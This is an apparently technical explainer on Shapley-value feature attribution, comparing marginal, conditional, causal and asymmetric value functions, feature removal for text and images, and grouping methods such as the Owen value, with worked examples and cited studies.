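A Shapley attribution depends on how the analyst fills in the absent features. A single baseline supplies their values directly. When the analyst compares against many past cases, there are several ways to choose the values, and some can assign half of the total score to an input the model ignores.

### Three value functions

Suppose a model takes a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, and an analyst wants its output when all that is known is that the person has a licence. The model still needs an age, so the analyst can supply one fixed age, the ages of everyone in the data, or the ages of licence holders only. These choices define the three standard value functions.

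| Value function | Formula | Age supplied for a licence holder |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | One fixed age, such as 40 |
| Marginal | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | Ages of everyone in the data, including children |
| Conditional | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Ages of licence holders only |

Here $x_S$ stands for the values of the present features, $\bar S$ for the set of absent ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that real cases occupy.

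*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how the single-baseline, marginal and conditional rules are related. A marginal score is the average of the single-baseline scores over baselines drawn from the data. The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent, because the present features then give no information about the absent ones.

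The marginal rule usually copies all the absent features from the same past case, so their values fit one another but may not fit those of the present features. Some methods instead draw each absent feature separately, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice also changes the scores. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often, its average output is 0.5 over whole cases but 0.25 over separate draws. The scores for the input (1, 1) add up to the model's output of 1 minus this average, so they total 0.5 with whole cases and 0.75 with separate draws.

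### Two identical inputs, worked in full

Janzing and colleagues use a similar pair of features to show how the marginal rule differs from the conditional one. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. They consider the attributions for the input (1, 1).

| Present features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
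|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when $x_2$ is present alone. The marginal rule sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from all the data, where it is 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional rule uses only cases with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is also always 1, so the output is 1.

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the scores:

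$$\text{Marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

$$\text{Conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ gets half of the total even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the condition that a feature must score zero if it never changes the value function $v$. Knowing $x_2$ reveals the value of $x_1$, so $x_2$ does change the conditional value function.

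The only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). On both, a model that returns $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the same output as the original model.

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
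| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 11 | −10 | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The conditional scores are identical because they depend only on outputs at inputs that occur. The marginal scores differ because they also use the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the last row, those outputs produce large scores of opposite sign for a model that returns only 0 or 1 on inputs that occur.

Features do not have to be identical for the rules to disagree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional scores for a linear model with two features that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$. The marginal scores are $\beta_1 x_1$ and $\beta_2 x_2$, and the conditional rule moves an amount $t$ from the second score to the first:

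$$t = \frac{\rho\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)}{2}, \qquad \phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + t, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 - t$$

If the model does not use the first feature ($\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 1$) and the correlation between the features is 0.8, the conditional scores for the input (1, 1) are 0.4 and 0.6.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index a score of zero. The conditional rule gave it some of the credit and gave the other features less.

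### Removal as an intervention on the model

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined absence by the conditional rule. Conditional averages are difficult to compute, so they used marginal averages as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that replacing it with a better estimate of the conditional average makes the explanations worse.

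Their argument applies the distinction between causes in the model and causes in the world. When someone changes the number in the model's income field, the postcode field stays as it was, however strongly income and postcode are correlated among real people. To find out what the present features contribute, the analyst holds their fields at the chosen values and lets the other fields vary as they usually do:

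$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that someone has set the features in $S$ to these values, rather than observed that they have them. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The derivation relies only on the fact that the model's inputs determine its output, not on any theory of how income affects where people live.

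In the identical-inputs example, typing a 1 into the second field does not change the first field, so the output stays the same. Under the conditional rule, the same 1 counts as evidence about the first field. Janzing and colleagues seem right that such evidence is irrelevant to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model uses the form.

### Inputs the model never met

The marginal rule breaks the correlations in the data, so it can build cases that could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with a driving licence. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census records, where the rule can produce a husband who has never married. For images, the rule combines some pixels from one picture with the remaining pixels from another. These inputs are off-distribution, so training does little to ensure that the model's outputs on them are sensible.

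In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider this the clearest reason to avoid the marginal rule. They tested its effect on outlier detection, using 10,000 artificial cases with 20 readings each. In 99% of the cases, every reading was a noisy copy of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five readings were copies of the opposite value. A tree-based detector separated the two groups perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the five opposite readings received the five highest scores.

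A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with the least noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. The marginal explanations went wrong because filling in absent features can mix readings from a case near 0 with readings from a case near 1, which produces an outlier even if both cases were normal.

This test defines the correct answer by how the data arose. It shows that marginal scores can be a poor guide to what is unusual about a case, but the scores may still accurately describe how the detector responds to mixed readings, since the detector did flag those mixtures.

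Frye and colleagues also see an advantage in giving the same conditional scores to models that agree on all realistic inputs. They argue that a difference between two formulas does not matter if it never affects a decision. Under the marginal rule, such a difference can dominate the scores, as it did for $11x_1 - 10x_2$. A developer could also use a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to mislead an auditor who relies on marginal scores.

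In another experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These figures matched the original model's conditional scores, averaged over people, but not its marginal scores. For an accurate model, then, the conditional rule shows which features carry information about the outcome.

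### What each rule costs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a "catch-22". The marginal rule depends on how the model extrapolates to unusual inputs, and that behavior may have little to do with what the model learned. The conditional rule requires a second model to describe how the features are related, so the explanation also depends on that model.

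The second model takes a lot of work to build because each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, and 20 features require more than a million distributions. Analysts have assumed bell-shaped distributions, trained generative networks to produce plausible values, or trained a network to estimate $v(S)$ directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies networks pretrained on tables of data, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator with a theory of its statistical error.

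Sundararajan and Najmi show why a simple way of handling absent features, averaging the model's output over past cases that match the present features exactly, fails for continuous measurements. If no other case shares any of the input's values, then once any feature is present, the only matching case is the input itself. The first feature added is therefore credited with the whole difference in output, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score.

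The problem appeared in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a little noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be.

A feature's conditional score can also fall as the feature increases, even when increasing it always raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model $f = 100x + y$ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of $y$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) but about −7.9 at (1, 1). It falls because $y = 0$ guarantees that the more important input, $x$, is 1, while $y = 1$ leaves $x$ equally likely to be 0 or 1.

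Another difficulty is that the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues add an exact copy of a column to a table. For instance, suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each input scores 0.375. If the table also contains $C$, a copy of $B$ that the model ignores, the conditional scores become 0.417 for $A$ and 0.167 each for $B$ and $C$. The marginal scores stay at 0.375 for $A$ and $B$, and $C$ scores zero.

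The marginal rule has the most trouble with columns calculated from other columns. Kumar and colleagues describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the third column is filled in from another case, it almost always stops matching that product, so the model is given an input unlike any in its training data. *RelShap* (2026) avoids this by calculating a derived feature from its source whenever the source is present. In its linear example, this moves half of the derived feature's marginal score to the source.

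Rozenfeld considers the problems of the marginal rule practical ones that more data or a model that extrapolates better could reduce. That is reasonable where data are sparse, but the rule can also produce logically impossible combinations, such as a married person who has never married, and more data cannot supply examples of those.

Users of SHAP software may not know which rule produced their scores. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, is meant to estimate conditional values but computes marginal ones. The original version for tree models estimated conditional values from the training cases that reached each branch. Janzing and colleagues note that its developers have since changed it.

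### Choosing a rule for the question

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither rule is right in general, and test each on the kind of question it suits. For the loan applicant, they trained a model to predict default on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them, in order of rank, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

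This result follows mathematically from their model being linear on the log-odds scale. The marginal score of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is its average, and this is how much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore confirms what marginal scores mean, but it is not independent evidence that they are better.

Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model of a type that tends to put weight on only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score. But marginal scores did about as well when the model was of a type that spreads weight across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took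 six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose reporting both a feature's direct effect on the model's output and its effect through correlated features. In one of their examples, a court's model predicts reoffending from a defendant's record and ignores race, although the two are correlated in the data. They think the defendant should see a score of zero for race. In another, a hospital's model predicts heart attacks from heart rate and ignores obesity. They want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

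Each conditional contribution splits into a direct part, the change in output from filling in the feature's own value, and a dependence part, the change from what that value implies about the absent features. For the two identical inputs, the 0.25 of $x_1$ is all direct and the 0.25 of $x_2$ is all dependence. The direct part of $x_1$ is smaller than its marginal score of 0.5 because when $x_2$ is added first, the value of $x_1$ is already known.

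In the hospital example, losing weight helps only if obesity raises heart rate. If a third factor caused both, the data could look the same, and the conditional score would suggest a remedy that does not work.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, deal with this by using a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which in the world. Their value function is

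$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Heskes and colleagues write the same formula as Janzing and colleagues but mean a different intervention by it. Janzing and colleagues change the number in the model's income field, whereas Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the person's income and letting the consequences spread to other features before running the model. A causal Shapley value therefore reflects how features affect one another in the world as well as how the model uses them.

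One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects temperature. Marginal scores are the same for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. Causal scores differ because 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

Frye, Rowat and Feige had earlier proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features arrive. If one feature causes another, the method averages only over orders in which the cause arrives first. It keeps the conditional value function but drops the requirement that interchangeable features receive the same score.

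The example with two identical inputs shows how these methods differ. The model still returns $x_1$, and the input is (1, 1). The marginal scores are (0.5, 0) and the ordinary conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25), regardless of how the two inputs are causally related.

| Relation between the inputs in the world | Causal scores | Asymmetric scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
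| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) |
| A hidden factor causes both | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Each influences the other | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the asymmetric method gives all the credit to $x_2$, while the causal method splits it between the two. Heskes and colleagues think either answer can be reasonable, depending on context. But they criticise the asymmetric method for giving credit to $x_2$ when a hidden factor causes both inputs, because changing $x_2$ would then have no effect on $x_1$.

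Rozenfeld notices that for two features, the ordinary conditional scores are the average of the asymmetric scores for the two opposite causal directions. In the table, the average of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule confuses correlation with causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. This conclusion is too broad, because the criticism applies to anyone who reads a conditional score as the effect of changing a feature, but not to a scientist who only wants to know which features are informative.

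Causal knowledge can change an explanation considerably. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the ordinary conditional scores, sex had a relatively small score because its influence on the prediction was divided among the features it helps to predict. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status, sex had the largest score.

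Asymmetric Shapley scores depend on the feature order that the analyst supplies. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1 and no order is given, each input scores 1/4. If the analyst puts $x_1$ before $x_2$, the scores change to 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, even though $x_1$ has no effect on $x_2$.

The inputs in that example are independent, so the marginal rule gives the same result. This result contradicts the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) that ordinary and asymmetric scores are identical under the marginal rule. The claim holds for models that add up a separate effect for each feature, but not for models with joint effects.

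Few analysts know the full causal graph. A user must supply at least a partial causal order to compute either kind of score with the software package *shapr* (2025). For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features share a hidden cause.

### What a score of zero means

People often read a score of zero as a sign that a feature is irrelevant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature can be irrelevant in several senses, and that the value function determines which one applies.

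| Value function | A feature is certain to score zero if |
|---|---|
| Single baseline | The model ignores it, or it equals its baseline value |
| Marginal | The model ignores it |
| Conditional | Learning its value never changes the expected output, whatever else is known |
| Causal | Setting its value in the world never changes the expected output, whatever else has been set |

These guarantees do not hold in reverse. Raskutti and colleagues stress that positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for "bad" in "not bad". A marginal score of zero for sex on one application therefore does not prove that a bank's model ignores sex. If the calculation is exact, a non-zero marginal score proves that the model uses that column, though possibly only in combinations of values that never occur. A non-zero conditional score does not show whether the model uses the column.

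An analyst also cannot rely on zeros to find the features that are safe to drop. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ adds no information about the outcome. But $X_1$ can improve predictions in coalitions without $X_3$, so its Shapley value is positive when the value function measures predictive accuracy.

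*MinShap* replaces the average contribution with the smallest one, which is zero for $X_1$. With two identical inputs, the smallest contribution is zero for both, since each is redundant once the other is present. The analyst can drop either input, but not both.

### Removing words and image regions

For text and images, analysts usually define the value function $v(S)$ implicitly, by choosing how to remove a word or a region. Sarpong and Commey warn that the output may drop after removal because the input has become unnatural, not because the removed part was important.

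Deleting a word shortens the text and shifts every later word. It can also leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" makes the review negative, so the change in output reflects a new statement as well as a missing word. Other deletions break the grammar, and the model may respond to that.

Replacing an absent word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, keeps the other words in place. Some language models are trained to predict the words behind such symbols. In a model that never saw the symbol in training, it acts as an unknown word with arbitrary effects. Even for a model trained with mask tokens, a sentence made up mostly of them may be unlike the training data, and Shapley values depend on the model's outputs for many such sentences.

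A third option is to have a language model write replacements that fit the remaining words, then average the explained model's output over them. This approximates the conditional rule and produces natural text, but the replacements can restore what the analyst removed. If a film review contains the phrase "dreadful, boring and far too long", a likely replacement for "dreadful" is another insult. The word then scores close to zero because the surrounding words make it predictable, even if the explained model relies on it. Drawing replacement words at random avoids this but produces nonsense.

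When absent words are deleted from "not bad", "bad" alone has an output of −3, and the scores are +2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Suppose a language model instead fills the gap before "bad". One time in five it writes "not", which gives an output of +2, and otherwise it writes a word that leaves the output at −3. The value of "bad" alone is now 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2. If the other values stay the same, the scores become +1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad".

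Image regions present similar choices.

| Replacement for the region | What the model receives | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black patch | A flat shape with sharp edges | The model may respond to the patch, and parts of that colour seem unimportant |
| Blur | The same colours and rough shapes without detail | Regions that matter for their colour or outline score too low |
| Region from another image | Real detail in the wrong surroundings | The new region may contain evidence for another class |
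| Region painted in by a generative model | A plausible complete picture | The generator may redraw the object, so its score shrinks |

Patches and blurs act as a single baseline, regions from other images follow the marginal rule, and generated regions approximate the conditional rule. With generated regions, the classifier's score when a feature is removed also depends partly on the generator's training data. For example, if the generator was trained mostly on images of boats on open water, it will tend to fill the gap left by a removed boat with another boat.

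## How splitting, merging or recoding features changes their scores

The analyst has to decide what counts as one feature before deciding how to fill in an absent one. For a language model, Sarpong and Commey list word fragments, tokens, phrases, sentences, documents, system prompts and retrieved passages as candidates. This choice affects Shapley values, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model outputs 12 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. The words share this joint effect equally, so each scores 6. Now suppose the analyst scores tokens instead, and the first word has three tokens while the second has one. The model outputs 12 only when all four tokens are present, so each token scores 3. The first word's total rises from 6 to 9, and the second word's score falls from 6 to 3.

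Someone who compares single tokens could conclude that the first word had become less important, because none of its tokens scores more than 3, but adding up their scores would lead to the opposite conclusion. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so this problem is especially likely in technical texts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, that breaks into several fragments.

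### The splitting rule

Take any group of features, such as the tokens of one word, and any joint effect with $k$ members inside the group and $m$ outside it. If the analyst scores the pieces separately, each of the $k+m$ members gets an equal share, so the group's total is $k/(k+m)$ of the effect. If the analyst scores the group whole, its $k$ members become one feature. The effect then has $1+m$ members, and the group gets $1/(1+m)$. The difference is

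$$\frac{k}{k+m} - \frac{1}{1+m} = \frac{m(k-1)}{(k+m)(1+m)}$$

This is zero only if $k = 1$ or $m = 0$. If $k = 1$, only one member of the group is in the effect, so merging doesn't change how many features share it. If $m = 0$, the effect has no members outside the group, so the group gets all of it whether or not it is merged. In every other case, the group gets a larger share when the analyst scores its members separately. For example, with one outside member, a word scored as a single feature gets 1/2 of the effect. The same word gets a total of 2/3 if it is split into two tokens, 3/4 if split into three and 10/11 if split into ten.

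Splitting can also lower a group's total score, by giving the group a larger share of a negative effect. Suppose the model recognises the first word from any one of its three tokens, and outputs 12 whenever the second word and at least one of these tokens are present. The second word triggers the output unless it is added first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so it scores 9. The three tokens score 1 each, for a total of 3.

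The rule gives the same answer. The second word has a joint effect of +12 with each single token, −12 with each pair of tokens and +12 with all three, so the tokens' total is $\tfrac12(36) - \tfrac23(36) + \tfrac34(12) = 3$. If the model's output depends on only one particular token, the total is 6, as it was for the whole word. The first word's total can be 9, 6 or 3, depending on how the model's output depends on fragments of the word.

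Scoring a word's tokens separately requires running the model on texts that contain only part of the word. These texts are often off-distribution, and scoring the word as a single feature never uses them. Splitting a feature therefore adds new inputs to the calculation, as well as increasing the number of features that share the credit.

Integrated gradients do not have this inconsistency, because the straight line from the baseline to the input moves all the pieces of a word together. For example, suppose each of the four tokens has a dial from 0 to 1, and the output is 12 times the product of the dials. When all the dials are at $\alpha$, every gradient is $12\alpha^3$, so each token scores 3 and the three tokens of the first word total 9. If one dial $g$ controls all three of those tokens and $b$ is the dial of the second word, the output is $12g^3b$ and the first word again scores 9.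 In general, the integrated gradient of a group equals the sum over its members. The first word's score still depends on how the model responds to partly present tokens, and it would be 6 if the output were $12gb$.

### Groups that act as one unit

Zheng and colleagues try to determine when a group of features acts as a unit inside a model, using two kinds of effect. An AND effect is the joint effect defined earlier. An OR effect appears when at least one member of the group is present. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough to make a sentiment model's output negative. Zheng and colleagues divide the model's output between AND and OR effects so that the total strength of the effects is as small as possible. The Shapley value divides each OR effect equally among its members, as it does each AND effect.

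They then define a score for a group $S$:

$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, I(T)$$

$I(T)$ is the AND effect plus the OR effect of the set $T$. Each effect is split equally among the features in its set. The group gets its members' shares of every effect that includes the whole group, and nothing from effects that include only part of it. For example, if a model responds to "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together, the group "raining" gets 2/5 of that effect.

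Their main theorem compares this score with the Shapley values of the group's members:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = \varphi(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \cap S \neq \emptyset \\ T \not\supseteq S}} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, I(T)$$

The last term collects every effect that covers some but not all of the group. Zheng and colleagues call it the conflict between the group's attribution and the attributions of its members. The term is zero if the model always uses the group as a whole.

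However, they introduce the conflict as a difference between Shapley values for two ways of dividing the input, and their group score is not the Shapley value of a merged feature. In the opening example, the only effect involves the second word and all three tokens of the first. The first word's group score is 3/4 of 12, or 9, which equals the sum of its token scores, so there is no conflict under their theorem. Recalculating the Shapley values with the first word as one feature gives it a score of 6. The table shows how the three calculations treat different effects for a word made of three tokens.

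| Members of the joint effect | Sum of token scores | Shapley value of the merged word | Group score of Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | All | All | 0 |
| All three tokens | All | All | All |
| One token and an outside word | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two tokens and an outside word | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three tokens and an outside word | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The first two columns differ because of effects that involve at least two features inside the group and at least one outside it. These include effects that cover the whole group, which the theorem does not count as a source of conflict. However, the theorem counts solo effects as conflict, although they don't make the two columns differ.

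The group score can therefore be far from the group's contribution to the output. "Not bad" scores +2 as a merged feature, but its group score is +6 if all effects are AND effects, because the group score excludes the solo effects of −1 and −3. Adding a word that the model ignores to any phrase reduces the phrase's group score to zero. The group score measures how much of the output comes from the whole group acting together, not the phrase's total influence.

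The group score also depends on how the model's output is divided into AND and OR effects. Suppose a model outputs −6 if "boring" or "disappointing" is present, and also if both are. Treating this as a single OR effect gives the pair a group score of −6. Using only AND effects gives −6 for each word alone and +6 for the pair, so the group score is +6. The method of Zheng and colleagues would select the first version because it is simpler. The merged feature scores −6 in both versions.

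To judge whether a group is a real unit for the model, they calculate what fraction of the effects involving the group cover all of it:

$$Q(S) = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}{\displaystyle\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\,\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)| + |I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}$$

The formula uses absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. If we count only AND effects, $Q$ for "not bad" is 6/(1 + 3 + 6) = 0.6.

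Zheng and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce 20 artificial functions with known joint effects, then tested $Q$. It averaged 0.948 for groups that the true effects always covered whole, 0.013 for groups that they only ever covered in part, and 0.590 for groups with some effects of each kind. These results are good evidence that $Q$ detects groups that act as units when the network has learned the intended function.

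Their evidence from language models is more limited. They trained BERT-large and LLaMA to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and chose ten words per sentence as features. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which splits the film title "blair witch", had a $Q$ of 0.425 in BERT-large. The intact phrase scored higher, as expected, but these are single examples, and 0.425 is far above the 0.013 of the artificial groups.

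$Q$ also doesn't show where a unit ends. In the opening example, the second word and any one token of the first together have a $Q$ of 1, because the only joint effect covers them both. The computation required also limits its use, since ten features already have 1,024 coalitions. When Zheng and colleagues applied the group score to a program that plays Go, professional players had to pick ten stones to study and treat the rest of the board as fixed.

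*Shapley Sets* (2023) instead proposes finding the groups automatically by decomposing the model's function into separate parts. If no joint effect combines features inside a group with features outside it, $m$ is zero for every effect in the group, and the members' scores add up to the group's merged score. Tabular data may have such groups, but in a language model the meaning of each word depends on the others, so the only such group may be the whole text.

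### The Owen value

An analyst who has already grouped the features can keep the groups and still score each feature. The standard method is the *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the feature orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively.

In the opening example, the second word then arrives either before or after all the tokens of the first word. If it arrives after them, it contributes 12. Otherwise, the last token to arrive contributes 12, and each token is last a third of the time.

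| Method | Each token of the first word | First word in total | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of words | – | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values of tokens | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Owen values of tokens, grouped by word | 2 | 6 | 6 |

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives the general formula. Let $M$ be the set of groups and $B_k$ the group that contains feature $i$:

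$$\mathrm{Owen}_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{B_k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)}{|M|\,|B_k| \binom{|M|-1}{|R|} \binom{|B_k|-1}{|T|}}$$

Here $R$ is the set of other groups already added, $Q_R$ contains all their members, and $T$ contains the members of the feature's own group added before it. Each joint effect is split equally among the groups involved, and each group's share is then split equally among its members that take part in the effect.

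The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the Shapley value of the merged group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) distinguishes the Owen value from merging because merging gives no information about the individual members. In its example, a fraud detector uses several warning signs from the same channel of evidence. The Owen value prevents the channel from gaining credit merely because it spans many columns, and still shows which warning sign mattered. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) likewise starts with Shapley values for groups and then divides each among the group's members.

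To put past values of the quantity it forecasts on an equal footing with other inputs, the forecasting paper first scores seven days of these values as one group, then divides that score among the days. Ordinary Shapley values would have given the seven days up to seven shares of any joint effect with another input.

The Owen value also needs fewer coalitions, because at most one group is ever partly present. Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, but with three groups of four the Owen value uses only 176. These coalitions are often more natural too. If each group is a word, for example, no text has more than one word with only some of its parts missing.

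Groups can also contain smaller groups, an extension that *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* credits to Winter in 1989. *ShapBPT* (2026) and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) apply it to images, which they divide into regions and then into ever smaller parts. This makes scores for small parts practical to compute, but the scores depend on the whole hierarchy. Suppose a model needs all four of its features to output 12. Two groups of two give each feature a score of 3. If the first two features instead form a group, which is combined with the third feature and then with the fourth, the scores are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6. Sarpong and Commey note that analysts who use hierarchical methods still have to choose the granularity in advance.

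For text, grammar can provide the hierarchy. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) use a dependency tree, which places each word below the word it depends on grammatically. Their method measures a word's contribution only in coalitions without words from deeper levels, so its scores do not satisfy completeness. They kept the top-scoring half of each sentence and measured how far the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words changed. For the language model Mistral 7B, the change was smaller than with sampled Shapley values on all three datasets, but for the older GPT-2 it was larger on all three. Using grammatical structure therefore does not reliably improve the scores.

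### Tokens, words and sentences

In experiments, the choice of units, such as words or sentences, affects both the altered texts that the model receives and the accuracy of the estimates. Rychener, Renard and colleagues measured the first effect with 10,000 Wikipedia passages in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020). They removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words from each passage, then compared the distributions of the internal summaries that the language model BERT produced for the original and altered passages. The distance from the originals was 8.6 with words removed and 4.1 with a sentence removed.

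A second test used classifiers trained to tell original texts from altered ones. Removing a single sentence was much harder to detect than removing five words, and for most of the language models the classifiers did little better than chance. But they still detected many of the missing sentences from RoBERTa's summaries.

Using words rather than sentences as features also greatly increases the number of coalitions. The passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about $3 \times 10^{41}$ coalitions of words but only about 34 of sentences. Twenty altered texts would cover more than half of the sentence coalitions and almost none of the word coalitions.

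Rychener and colleagues then compared a sentence-based method with LIME, which removes random sets of features, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. The classifier had to decide whether a passage could answer a question, and the correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. With ten altered texts, the sentence-based method scored 88.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct sentence. LIME, with its word scores summed by sentence, scored 37.7 with ten altered texts and 58.0 with a hundred.

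The test favours using sentences as features because its correct answers are sentences. The two methods also choose their altered texts differently, since the sentence-based one removes as few sentences as possible. Still, LIME improved with more samples, which suggests that many of its errors came from sampling too few coalitions of features.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, made a closer comparison by using SHAP to score the same sentences in two ways. The direct method removes whole sentences, and the indirect method adds up the scores of their tokens. They used 12 combinations of four language models and three types of text: film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. To test the scores, they removed sentences from the highest-scoring down and recorded what percentage of the text they had to remove before the prediction changed. A lower percentage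 means the scores identified more influential sentences. The results for BERT were as follows.

| Sentence scores | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, direct | 61% | 55% | 57% |
| SHAP, summed over tokens | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients, summed over tokens | 78% | 60% | 67% |

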